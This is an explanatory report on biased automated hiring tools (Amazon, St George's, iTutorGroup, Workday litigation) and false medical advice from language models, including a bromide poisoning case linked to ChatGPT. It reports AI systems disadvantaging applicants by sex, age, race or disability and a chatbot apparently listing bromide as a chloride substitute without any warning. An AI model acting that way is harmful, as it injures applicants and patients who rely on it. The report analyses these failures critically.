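# Biased hiring algorithms and hallucinated medical advice as AI safety failures

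## What the two failures are

A biased hiring algorithm is software that screens job applicants and disadvantages some of them because of race, sex, age, disability or a trait correlated with one of these. Hallucinated medical advice is false medical information that a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, presents as fact. People often cite both as AI safety failures because nobody intended the harm.

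Amazon built an experimental program that rated job applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the program marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as Dastin reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). Amazon had trained it on résumés submitted over ten years, mostly by men.

A 60-year-old man replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT, according to the case report *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He came to an emergency department fearing that his neighbour was poisoning him, and spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning.

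### Hiring tools

An automated hiring tool scores, ranks, filters or interviews job applicants. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination, notes in its guidance that employers also use such software for performance reviews, promotions and dismissals. An applicant may encounter tools of three different designs between the application and the interview.

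The simplest hiring software applies fixed rules that a person wrote. For example, an online form asks whether the applicant holds a nursing licence, and the software rejects everyone who answers no. Rules like this usually run first, before anyone opens the résumé. Anyone with access to the rule can read it, so an openly discriminatory one is easy to recognise. But a rule can also disadvantage a group without mentioning it. If more women than men in the applicant pool have left work to raise children, rejecting everyone with a year's gap in employment will affect women more. The gap is then a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for something else, in this case sex.

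A model trained on past decisions contains no rule of that kind. Its makers give it old applications and their outcomes, such as who got the job or a good review, and training finds the features that went along with success. The model then scores new applicants, typically after fixed rules have removed the plainly ineligible, and a recruiter reads from the top of the list. The recruiter never gets to the applicant in 400th place, so nobody formally rejects them. Some vendors apply the same technique later in hiring, to tests or recorded video interviews.

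In the newest design, a general-purpose language model screens candidates by following written instructions, called a prompt. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager, gave it a job posting and one candidate's profile, and required a one-word answer, yes to advance the candidate to a phone screen or no to stop there. This set-up doesn't use the employer's own hiring records, so whatever the model associates with a name or a college comes from its general training. An employer can change the criteria just by rewriting the prompt.

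An employer can use all three in a row, and an applicant who hears nothing back then cannot tell which one ended the application.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It takes in the text so far, which includes the user's question, instructions from the company that runs the service and perhaps some documents, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Gao and colleagues set their models to always take the most probable token so that each decision would be repeatable. Chat products usually allow some randomness, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers. The model learns the probabilities in training, first by predicting an enormous body of text and then from examples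 and ratings of good answers, which teach it to respond to requests. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (2026), a review for doctors, describes this process as predicting the most probable sequence. That is broadly accurate, though many current models also write out intermediate reasoning or search the web before they answer. This matters for medical advice because the basic loop has no step that compares a sentence with the facts, so a model can produce an invented dose by the same procedure, and in the same tone, as a correct one.

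### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US employment law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex, age or disability. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice screens out a protected group at a higher rate without adequate justification. Disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which an employer required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disadvantaged Black applicants and employees. The Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without discriminatory intent.

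A language model that changes its answer when only the applicant's name changes does not fit neatly into either of these two forms. This looks like disparate treatment because the answer depends on a cue to race or sex, but no person decided that it should.

The usual first check for disparate impact is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and a tool advances 30 of the men and 18 of the women. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.18, so the impact ratio is 0.18/0.30 = 0.60. This is well below the threshold of four-fifths, or 0.8, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024).

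Falling short is a warning sign. It is not proof of unlawful discrimination, and SHRM, the professional association for human resources managers, describes the four-fifths guideline as "not intended as a legal definition". One reason is chance. If a firm has ten applicants of each sex and advances three men and two women, the ratio is 0.67, and a single further woman would bring it to 1. Even in the example with 200 applicants, a standard approximate test says that luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. The other reason is that the law allows for justification. As the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out, a claim that gets as far as trial has three steps:

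1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes the disparity.
2. The employer may answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Researchers often report a different number, the callback gap, which is the difference in percentage points between two groups' rates of advancing. In the example it is 12 points. If the tool had advanced 90 men and 78 women, the gap would still be 12 points, but the ratio would be 0.87, above the threshold. When very few people advance, the gap can be small even though the ratio is alarmingly low. If 3 per cent of one group and 2 per cent of the other advance, the gap is one point and the ratio is 0.67.

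The legal standing of disparate impact is in dispute. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US government on law from within the Justice Department, told the EEOC in June 2026 that the agency's guidelines on selection procedures are unconstitutional. The office says disparate-impact liability covers only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and that an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. It mainly worries that employers who fear bad statistics will hire by race to improve them. It points to New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters outscored others on a promotion exam and the city threw out the results. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, takes the opposing view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, arguing that the 1964 Civil Rights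 Act sets the right test for any screening device, including a machine: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

This dispute matters for software because, if liability depends on signs of intent, it would seem very hard to hold anyone liable for a model that unintentionally learned its bias from data. The statute remains in force for now, and Christopher Patrick, an employment lawyer, told SHRM that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. The EEOC has moved to rescind its guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The ratio remains a useful measurement whatever happens to the guidelines.

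### Hallucination and other medical errors

A hallucination is a fluent statement that a language model presents as fact but that is false or has no support in its sources. Outdated facts are also false, but they aren't hallucinations, because good sources once supported them. Other errors involve no false statement.

| Error | What has gone wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The claim is false or has no source | The answer cites a trial that never took place, as proof that daily aspirin cannot cause bleeding |
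| Outdated fact | Doctors once accepted the claim and no longer do | The answer tells healthy people in their sixties to start daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack |
| Omission | The answer is correct but lacks something the person needs | The answer explains the benefits of aspirin to someone on the blood thinner warfarin and leaves out the added risk of bleeding |
| Wrong judgement of urgency | The facts are right and the advice on how soon to act is wrong | The answer tells someone with crushing chest pain to book an appointment for next week |
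| True statement out of context | The claim holds in one setting and does harm in another | The answer says that aspirin brings down a fever, to the parent of a child with flu, for whom aspirin carries a risk of a rare and dangerous illness |

These categories overlap. The answer about the child with flu is also an omission, because a warning would have fixed it. Still, much of what the press and the research literature report as "hallucinated medical advice" is one of the four other errors. The bromide poisoning is probably an example, since bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning. The man's doctors wrote of "decontextualized information", but without his chat log they could not know what he had read.

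The distinction affects which fixes and tests work. A search tool that fetches the current guideline would correct the outdated answer but wouldn't help a patient who takes warfarin and doesn't mention it. A test that counts false sentences would give full marks to the answer about chest pain. In *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) separate the abilities involved on a five-level scale adapted from a framework for assessing doctors. The lowest level is recognising medical facts and terms, and the next is sorting cases by urgency. Diagnosis, treatment recommendations and handling a changing case are above these. They tested 18 models on 5,000 items, and no one type of model did best throughout. Models specialised for medicine tended to do better on diagnosis, while general models often did better on decision support and dialogue. A high score for medical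 knowledge is therefore weak evidence that a model will send the right people to an emergency department.

### Unintended harm, misuse and accidents

Harm is unintended when neither the developer, the organisation deploying the system, nor the user meant to cause it. In misuse, someone intends the harm, or at least the wrongful act, and uses the AI system to carry it out. Examples include an employer who sets a hiring tool to reject everyone over fifty and a supplement seller who has a chatbot write up fake cancer cures.

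A person can break a product's terms without meaning any harm. In Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, an OpenAI spokesperson responded to the bromide case by pointing to service terms under which ChatGPT is not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. The man may have broken those terms, but he was trying to eat better.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of much larger dangers, notes that a system can carry out its task effectively and still cause what its designers wanted to avoid. For example, a hiring model that faithfully reproduces ten years of lopsided decisions has worked as built.

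A company that learns of a skew in its system and keeps using it is harder to classify. The harm is still unintended in the sense above, because the company does not aim at it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which harm is an accident only if the developers had good intentions, followed reasonable safety practices and did not realise what would follow. Some of the best-known hiring and medical cases might not meet that definition, depending on who knew what and when.

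*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) offers a broader definition. It describes an accident as a situation in which a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system designed and deployed for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". The paper sorts accidents by where the process went wrong. The designer may have specified the wrong objective, as when an employer wants to know who would do the job well but the hiring model learns to predict whom managers used to pick. The right objective may be too expensive to check often, as when a developer cannot have a doctor review every medical answer during training. Or the objective may be right but the training data poor or insufficient.

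Whether "safety" is the right word for these failures is disputed, partly because Amodei and colleagues list fairness as a related topic, separate from accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares their categories with real-world cases and finds aspects of the problem that such frameworks do not adequately address. Until this report takes up that dispute, it uses "safety failure" to mean an accident in Amodei and colleagues' sense.

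### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about the two failures comes from individual cases, theory, experiments and measurements in the field. A case proves that a failure can happen and sometimes reveals how, but it can't show how often. The record of a case is also often incomplete, as with the missing chat log. Cases reach the public through journalists, lawsuits and medical journals, which all favour striking ones.

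Theory explains why a system trained in a certain way should fail in a certain direction, and it can predict where the errors will cluster. Only measurement can show how large the effect is in a product that its makers have since patched.

Experiments are best at isolating a cause. Gao and colleagues gave each model 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from the names. But the setup was artificial, since the applicants were invented and no recruiter could overrule the model. Medical experiments that use vignettes are artificial too, because these short written patient cases tend to be tidier than what a frightened person types.

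Field measurements follow real applicants and patients, so they come closest to measuring how much harm occurs, but they are also the hardest to interpret. Men and women who apply to a firm differ in experience as well as sex, and researchers cannot tell from a low impact ratio which difference the tool responded to. Employers and vendors also hold most of the records and largely decide which ones others can see.

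## Documented cases of discriminatory hiring software

Five cases come up repeatedly in writing about discriminatory screening software, and the evidence for them varies widely. A public inquiry upheld the allegations against St George's Hospital Medical School, and the school accepted them, but the lawsuit against Workday has not reached trial.

| Case | Who was reportedly disadvantaged | Standing |
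|---|---|---|
| St George's Hospital Medical School, 1980s | Women and people with non-European names | Official inquiry upheld it; the school accepted it |
| Amazon, 2014 to 2017 | Women | Insiders reported it to Reuters |
| iTutorGroup, settled 2023 | Women of 55 and over, men of 60 and over | Settled without a finding; the company denied it |
| Intuit and HireVue, complaint of 2025 | A Deaf Indigenous employee | Alleged; both companies deny it |
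| Workday, sued 2023 | Applicants who are over 40, Black, female or disabled | Alleged; Workday denies it |

### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1980s St George's, a medical school in London, used a computer program to decide which applicants to interview. This was admissions rather than hiring, but the program did the same job as a résumé screener. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote it to reduce the work of selection, and hoped it would also remove inconsistencies in how admissions staff chose applicants by hand. He modelled the program on the staff's past decisions and adjusted it until its gradings closely matched theirs.

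The application form did not ask about race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth and deducted points from applicants it classed as non-European. It also deducted points from women, though fewer. The Commission for Racial Equality, which then enforced Britain's law against race discrimination, estimated that as many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their race or sex.

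Franglen's program falls between a set of fixed rules and a trained model. He wrote the deductions into the code as numbers, so anyone who read the code could find them, but he arrived at those numbers by imitating the staff's existing decisions. The program's close agreement with the staff must have looked like proof that it worked, although it also meant that the program had copied their prejudice.

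Two senior lecturers at the school, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission in December 1986. They had recently published an article accusing several other London medical schools of racist and sexist selection. In *A racist episode*, Collier (2020) recalls that Franglen turned pale when the subject came up and replied, "It used to be worse". Collier took this as confirmation, and the two lecturers wrote to the Commission the next day.

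The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988. Four days later, an education minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its admissions procedures, according to *St George's Medical School* (1988) in Hansard, the official parliamentary record. None of the other four cases has ended with the accused organisation accepting the allegations as proven.

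Whether the program counts as an accident depends on what Franglen knew. He wanted faster and more consistent selection, and he may have seen imitating the staff as a neutral way to get it. But a programmer who writes a deduction for non-European names almost certainly knows about it. His reply to Collier also suggests that he knew of some bias, although the "it" in that reply could mean either the program or the earlier selection by hand. If he knew, the case does not meet the strict definition of an accident in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which requires that the developers did not realise what would follow.

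### Amazon's recruiting model

Amazon's program learned its bias against women from data rather than from an explicit rule. Dastin based his account on five unnamed people familiar with the project. The team began in 2014 and built about 500 models, each for one type of job in one location. The models learned to recognise some 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés. They gave little weight to skills that most technical applicants list, such as the ability to write code, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

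The penalty on the word "women's" would have affected, for example, the captain of a women's chess club. The program also marked down graduates of two women's colleges. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), suggests this happened because presumably few of Amazon's existing engineers had attended those colleges. The name of the college therefore worked as a proxy for sex.

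Amazon's engineers edited the program to treat these terms as neutral. That removed the penalties they had found, but the models could still have sorted candidates by sex in other ways. A full repair would have been hard, because although engineers could delete "women's" from the vocabulary with little loss, deleting an ordinary verb like "executed" might also remove information about an applicant's work.

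Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* attributes the decision to the danger that the program would learn new ways to discriminate. Dastin also reported that the program often recommended unqualified people and that its results were close to random. Both accounts can be true, because mostly random scores can still include a consistent penalty for women. An employer that tested only for sex bias could have removed that penalty and kept a tool that was useless for hiring.

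How much harm the program did is unclear. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the rankings but never relied on them alone. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Seeing a ranking can affect whose résumé a recruiter opens first. Nobody has identified a woman who was denied a job at Amazon because of the program, or published the rates at which it recommended men and women.

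The Amazon case is good evidence that a model can learn to penalise women without being instructed to, and that its developers may struggle to say when they have fixed the problem. But one abandoned prototype cannot establish Goodman's broader conclusion that software which looks for résumés like those in its training data is "virtually guaranteed" to reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce.

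### iTutorGroup

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC sued the company in 2022, alleging that it had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The software asked for a date of birth and, by the agency's count, turned away more than 200 people because of the answer.

One of those applicants discovered the rule, according to the agency's complaint. HR Dive, a human resources trade publication, reported that she received an immediate rejection when she gave her real date of birth, but the company offered her an interview when she reapplied about a day later with a more recent date and otherwise identical information. This was in effect a paired-résumé audit with a single pair, and it worked because the rule was absolute. If a model had lowered her chance of an interview from 30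 to 20 per cent, both applications would probably have failed and she would not have discovered the bias.

iTutorGroup settled in August 2023 for $365,000, or about $1,800 for each rejected applicant, and denied the allegations. The settlement was a consent decree, which a judge approves without a trial or a ruling on who is right. According to Akin Gump's *EEOC Settles Over Recruiting Software in Possible First Ever AI-Related Case*, the company had to let the rejected applicants reapply, report the outcomes to the EEOC and explain in detail any decision not to make an offer. The EEOC noted in its announcement that the company had stopped hiring tutors in the United States, so the right to reapply was probably worth little.

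Many reports called this the EEOC's first case of AI discrimination in hiring. The law firm Seyfarth objects in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), its review of the agency's lawsuits, that rejecting people whose birth dates are already known requires no AI or machine learning. That is correct, since a form with a two-line rule would be enough. The case still belongs in an account of automated hiring tools, because such tools can run on fixed rules.

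If the EEOC's allegations are true, iTutorGroup's discrimination was deliberate, and listing it among AI safety failures wrongly treats it as an accident. A person must have chosen the two age limits, including the lower one for women, which makes this a clear case of disparate treatment. The company may have wanted only to please its customers, and may have borne older tutors no ill will, but it would still have intended to reject them for their age. The software carried out the company's rule quickly and out of sight, so no recruiter had to look at an older applicant's form and turn it down.

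### Intuit and HireVue

In March 2025, the ACLU and other legal groups filed a complaint against Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, and HireVue, which supplies software for video interviews. They filed it with the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency on behalf of a Deaf Indigenous woman, an Intuit employee who had applied for promotion to a seasonal manager's job. The complaint concerns disability and a recorded interview.

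According to the complaint, Intuit required her to take an automated video interview through HireVue's platform. She asked for a human captioner so she could follow it, and Intuit refused. She did not get the promotion, and the feedback advised her to practise active listening. The complaint argues that automated speech recognition works less well for deaf speakers and for people who speak some dialects of English, so software that relies on it will underrate them.

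Transcription errors could cause hiring software to discriminate against applicants with disabilities. The software first turns a recording into text, and a model then scores the text for qualities such as clear communication. If the transcription gets every fourth word wrong, the model receives a garbled version of a good answer and gives it a low score. This could happen even if the model was never instructed to consider disability and scores accurate transcripts well.

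These allegations are unproven, and both companies reject them. HireVue's chief executive said Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment in this hiring process. If that is right, no model scored the woman's answers, and the case is about an employer refusing her a captioner. The refusal could still be unlawful, but it would not be an example of a biased algorithm.

### Mobley v. Workday

The largest case concerns Workday. More than 11,500 organisations use its software to manage staff and recruitment. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its screening tools and that all of them rejected him. Three more named applicants have since joined the lawsuit. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against them or anyone else.

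The plaintiffs point out that some rejections arrived within hours, and they question whether a person had read the applications. They argue that Mobley's résumé could have indicated his race because it lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college. They also allege that Workday trains its models on information about employers' existing staff (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). If so, the tools could have become biased in the same way as Amazon's. Workday disputes the claim about training and says that its tools assess qualifications and do not use or identify traits such as race, age and disability.

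Workday's denial doesn't fully answer the allegation, because a college or an employment gap can still act as a proxy for a protected trait. But Mobley's rejections don't prove his case either. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who testified that employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance, only about one person in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. But the chances vary widely between jobs and between people, and the people who submit 100 applications are mostly those whose earlier ones failed. A long run of rejections is therefore a reason to investigate the software, but only weak evidence that it discriminates.

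Three features are in dispute. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job. Fetch searches for past applicants a recruiter might consider for a new opening. Spotlight and Fetch come from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024, after the lawsuit began.

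### Whether a vendor can be liable

US employment discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Workday did not employ or reject any of these applicants on its own behalf. Mobley's lawyers therefore needed a theory that extended the law to a supplier. They first argued that Workday was an employment agency. The court rejected this argument because nothing in the complaint showed that Workday recruited candidates for its customers, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

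The plaintiffs also argued that Workday acts as the employers' agent, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed that claim to proceed. She reasoned that employers have traditionally decided which applicants to reject or advance, and that if they hand that function to Workday's software, Workday may be liable as their agent. She decided only that the claim was plausible on the facts alleged, which the plaintiffs still have to prove.

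Lin illustrated the limit of the theory with the example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet program to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40. The program's maker would not be the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools do take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, concludes that an employer remains responsible for criteria that it sets itself. By that reasoning, iTutorGroup would be responsible for its age limits even if another company had supplied the software.

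Responsibility is harder to assign when a vendor supplies the model and the employer supplies the settings. Suppose an employer asks for ten years of continuous experience and the vendor's model scores people with long careers lower than they deserve. Both affect who gets an interview, but the applicant sees only the rejection. Workday argues that its customers control how they sort, review and reject applicants. The argument for treating a vendor as the employer's agent is that otherwise the employer could blame the software while the vendor blamed the employer. A flaw in a vendor's model can also affect applicants to hundreds of employers, and no single employer has records that would show the whole pattern.

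Lin dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so the case depends on the software's effects. The race and sex claims rely on disparate impact, a doctrine the Office of Legal Counsel now wants to narrow. The EEOC supported Mobley at this stage and cited its own guidance on software and adverse impact. The agency later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

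### The age collective and the 2026 rulings

On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the age claim against Workday go forward as a nationwide collective action. The claim was brought under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over. People must opt in to join a collective action, whereas a class action for damages normally includes everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out. The order was preliminary. It allowed Mobley to notify other applicants, but Workday could still argue later, with more evidence, that their situations were too different for a single case.

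Bloomberg Government described the standard at this stage as a "low bar". Mobley had to allege a common policy that affected everyone, and Lin accepted that the use of Workday's AI recommendation system was one. The collective includes only people whose applications went through features that the employer had turned on. Workday wanted to exclude the HiredScore features, but Lin ruled that they were part of the same platform. PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit* reported that she left the question of how much the scoring methods differed until the decertification stage.

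In January 2026 Workday tried to end the age claim by arguing that the act protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts had taken that view, and Congress had tried and failed to amend the act to cover applicants. Lin rejected the argument in March. She found the EEOC's long-standing interpretation persuasive and noted that the Supreme Court had refused to draw conclusions from failed amendments in similar disputes (HR Dive, 2026). She also dismissed some California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs try again. The plaintiff with the disability claim, a cancer survivor with asthma, had not explained how the software would disadvantage her.

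Their new complaint supplied a mechanism by alleging that the tools used employment gaps, medical leave, and patterns of treatment and recovery, which often accompany illness. On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed this claim to proceed. She also rejected Workday's argument that California law did not protect people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state. She held that Workday, which has its headquarters in California, could be liable under state law for what it allegedly did there. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure for adding it, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

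According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, the plaintiffs had also added, without permission, a new theory that Workday was itself the employer. Lin threw it out, which makes the agent theory more important to their case.

In June, Lin ruled only that certain claims could continue, but ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* presented the ruling as permission for a class action. The plaintiffs did not ask her to certify a class until 14 September. They want to represent applicants nationwide who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability.

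### The dispute over evidence

Workday responded on 10 November 2026 with two filings. One opposes the proposed classes, which it says would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years. The other asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. If she agrees, those people will have to pursue their claims individually. The evidence in a disparate-impact case is mostly statistical, so a single applicant would need much the same expensive analysis as the whole group.

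Workday's main argument against the collective is that "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of those 15,000 people. Each customer decides whether to enable the disputed features, so an application can pass through Workday's software without being processed by them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports from the filings that 112 of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not, so fewer than one in five could have used the features on an applicant.

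This is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, but the figures count employers, not applications. If the 112 employers include the largest recruiters, the share of applications that went through the features could be much higher. It could also be lower if those employers used the features for only a few jobs.

Workday adds that the applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both sets of employers. That shows very little, because only about one application in 13 leads to an offer, so most people will receive a rejection or silence from any employer, whether or not its software is fair. It would be more useful to know whether older applicants did worse relative to younger ones where an employer had turned the feature on.

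Nobody in the case has compared selection rates by age. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it. Without ages, an analyst can't calculate an impact ratio between applicants aged 40 or over and younger ones. Data on the collective's members alone wouldn't be enough, since they are all 40 or over and the ratio also requires younger applicants. An analyst might estimate ages from graduation dates, but the estimates would be poor for people who studied late or left the dates out.

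Workday also says that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Causation matters at the first step of a disparate-impact claim, which requires linking the disparity to a particular practice. Even if older applicants did receive fewer interviews, recruiters might have preferred younger people whatever the software recommended, so an analyst would have to separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the recruiters' own preferences.

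In May 2026 the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled them. The question came up again in July because the records are stored on Workday's servers, and the plaintiffs lost again. Strydom reports that the records are in separate, password-protected accounts, which Workday's contracts prohibit it from freely accessing. The court also held that Workday could withhold its own bias tests of Candidate Skills Match. The tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data for them and used the results to give legal advice. Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but the plaintiffs can't inspect these tests.

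The plaintiffs' lawyers could also have demanded records from the employers. Workday gave them a customer list on 7 October 2025. In a later order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that they had not subpoenaed any third party and appeared not to have opened whole volumes of the documents they had received. The judge wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. Some of the gaps that Workday now points to may therefore be the fault of the plaintiffs' lawyers, and not evidence about the software.

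The parties still disagree about what the applicants have in common. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It says recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject, so a court would have to examine job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. Two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and customers configure them separately. The plaintiffs argue that one company's AI helped to sort all the applicants.

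Workday's argument is a stronger objection to a single class covering all three features than to the claim that a vendor's software can cause harm. Fetch brings up past applicants for new jobs, while Candidate Skills Match grades people who have just applied, so bias in one would be little evidence of bias in the other. The software could still cause harm when recruiters make every final decision, because they may read only the applications marked "strong". A separate class for each feature, limited to people who applied to employers that had enabled it, would answer part of the objection.

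Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Her decision will settle who can sue together, and leave open whether the software discriminated.

### How cases come to light

Each of these cases came to light because someone was in an unusual position. Burke and Collier had already studied discrimination at other medical schools when they reported their own school, and people who knew about Amazon's project were willing to talk to a reporter. iTutorGroup's applicant thought of changing her date of birth. Most rejected applicants get no explanation and have no other application to compare theirs with, so they would have little reason to suspect that a model had taken a few points off for a gap in employment.

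More than 80 per cent of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys cited in a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. Reuters also reported that there has been little litigation over these tools. Experts have suggested that this is because many applicants don't know when an employer uses such software and because suing over new technology is complicated. The small number of cases could therefore mean that discrimination is rare or that people rarely detect it.

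The St George's and Amazon cases show in some detail how screening software comes to discriminate. To estimate how often it does, researchers would need selection rates from a broad sample of employers, including those never accused of discrimination. Even a final judgment in Mobley's case would not provide those rates. A ruling for the plaintiffs would concern particular features at the employers that enabled them, and Workday might win only because age data were missing.

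## Documented cases of false medical advice

A claim that false medical advice from a language model injured someone requires evidence that the model gave the advice, that the advice was false, that the person acted on it, and that doing so caused the injury. Each of the best-known cases lacks independent evidence for at least one of these points. Hospitals usually document the injury well, because they treat it. The advice is harder to recover because it was given in a private conversation that the patient may have deleted or may never mention.

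### The bromide case

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a man with bromide poisoning who had been reading about the harms of table salt, or sodium chloride. He was surprised to find only material about eating less sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. He consulted ChatGPT and then bought sodium bromide online.

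The patient had no psychiatric history, and when he arrived at the hospital he didn't mention taking any medicines or supplements. A blood test gave a chloride reading of 126 millimoles per litre, well above the normal range of 98 to 108, although he had been avoiding chloride for months. The laboratory measured chloride with an electrode that also responds to bromide, so a large amount of bromide raises the reading. The doctors consulted poison control specialists, ruled out other explanations and concluded that bromide was the most likely cause. By then he was very thirsty but suspicious of any water they offered him. Within a day he was seeing and hearing things that weren't there, and he tried to escape. The staff put him on an involuntary psychiatric hold and gave him an antipsychotic drug.

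His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the upper limit of the reference range (0.9 to 7.3). His symptoms improved over the three weeks in hospital, and he was still well without the antipsychotic two weeks after he left. He had also been living on an extremely restrictive vegetarian diet and lacked vitamin B12, and a B12 deficiency alone can cause psychiatric symptoms. But doctors have long known that bromide can cause psychosis. In the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained it, they thought it contributed to as many as 8 per cent of psychiatric admissions. This man's level was so high that there is little reason to doubt that he swallowed a great deal of bromide and that it made him ill.

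The man's doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so there is no record of what it wrote. Judging from the dates, they think he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the answer included bromide. It also included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This test is good evidence that ChatGPT could produce such an answer, but it doesn't show what ChatGPT told the man, because earlier messages influence later answers and he may have worded his question quite differently.

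The wording of the man's question matters because an answer that is correct about chemistry could be false as diet advice. Chloride and bromide are chemically similar, and people use sodium bromide to disinfect hot tubs. If he asked what he could eat instead of salt, an answer that suggested bromide was dangerously false. If he asked only what can replace chloride, the answer may have been correct and he misapplied it. The case report says he had read that the swap was possible, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning", which leaves both possibilities open.

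The doctors argue that a medical expert would be very unlikely to mention sodium bromide to a patient looking for a substitute for table salt. They are surely right, but they assume the man made clear that he wanted something to eat.

OpenAI's spokesperson referred Live Science to the company's service terms and its terms of use, which tell people not to rely on ChatGPT's output as a sole source. According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, the spokesperson also said that OpenAI's safety teams were working to reduce the risks and to train its products to prompt users to seek professional advice. Such a prompt might not have helped here, because a question about replacing chloride may not look medical. The model would probably have been more useful if it had asked what the replacement was for.

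### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are summaries written by a language model that Google shows at the top of its search results. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that some of these summaries gave misleading health information. Its reporters could read the summaries and ask specialists about them, so the evidence of what the model wrote is much better than in the bromide case.

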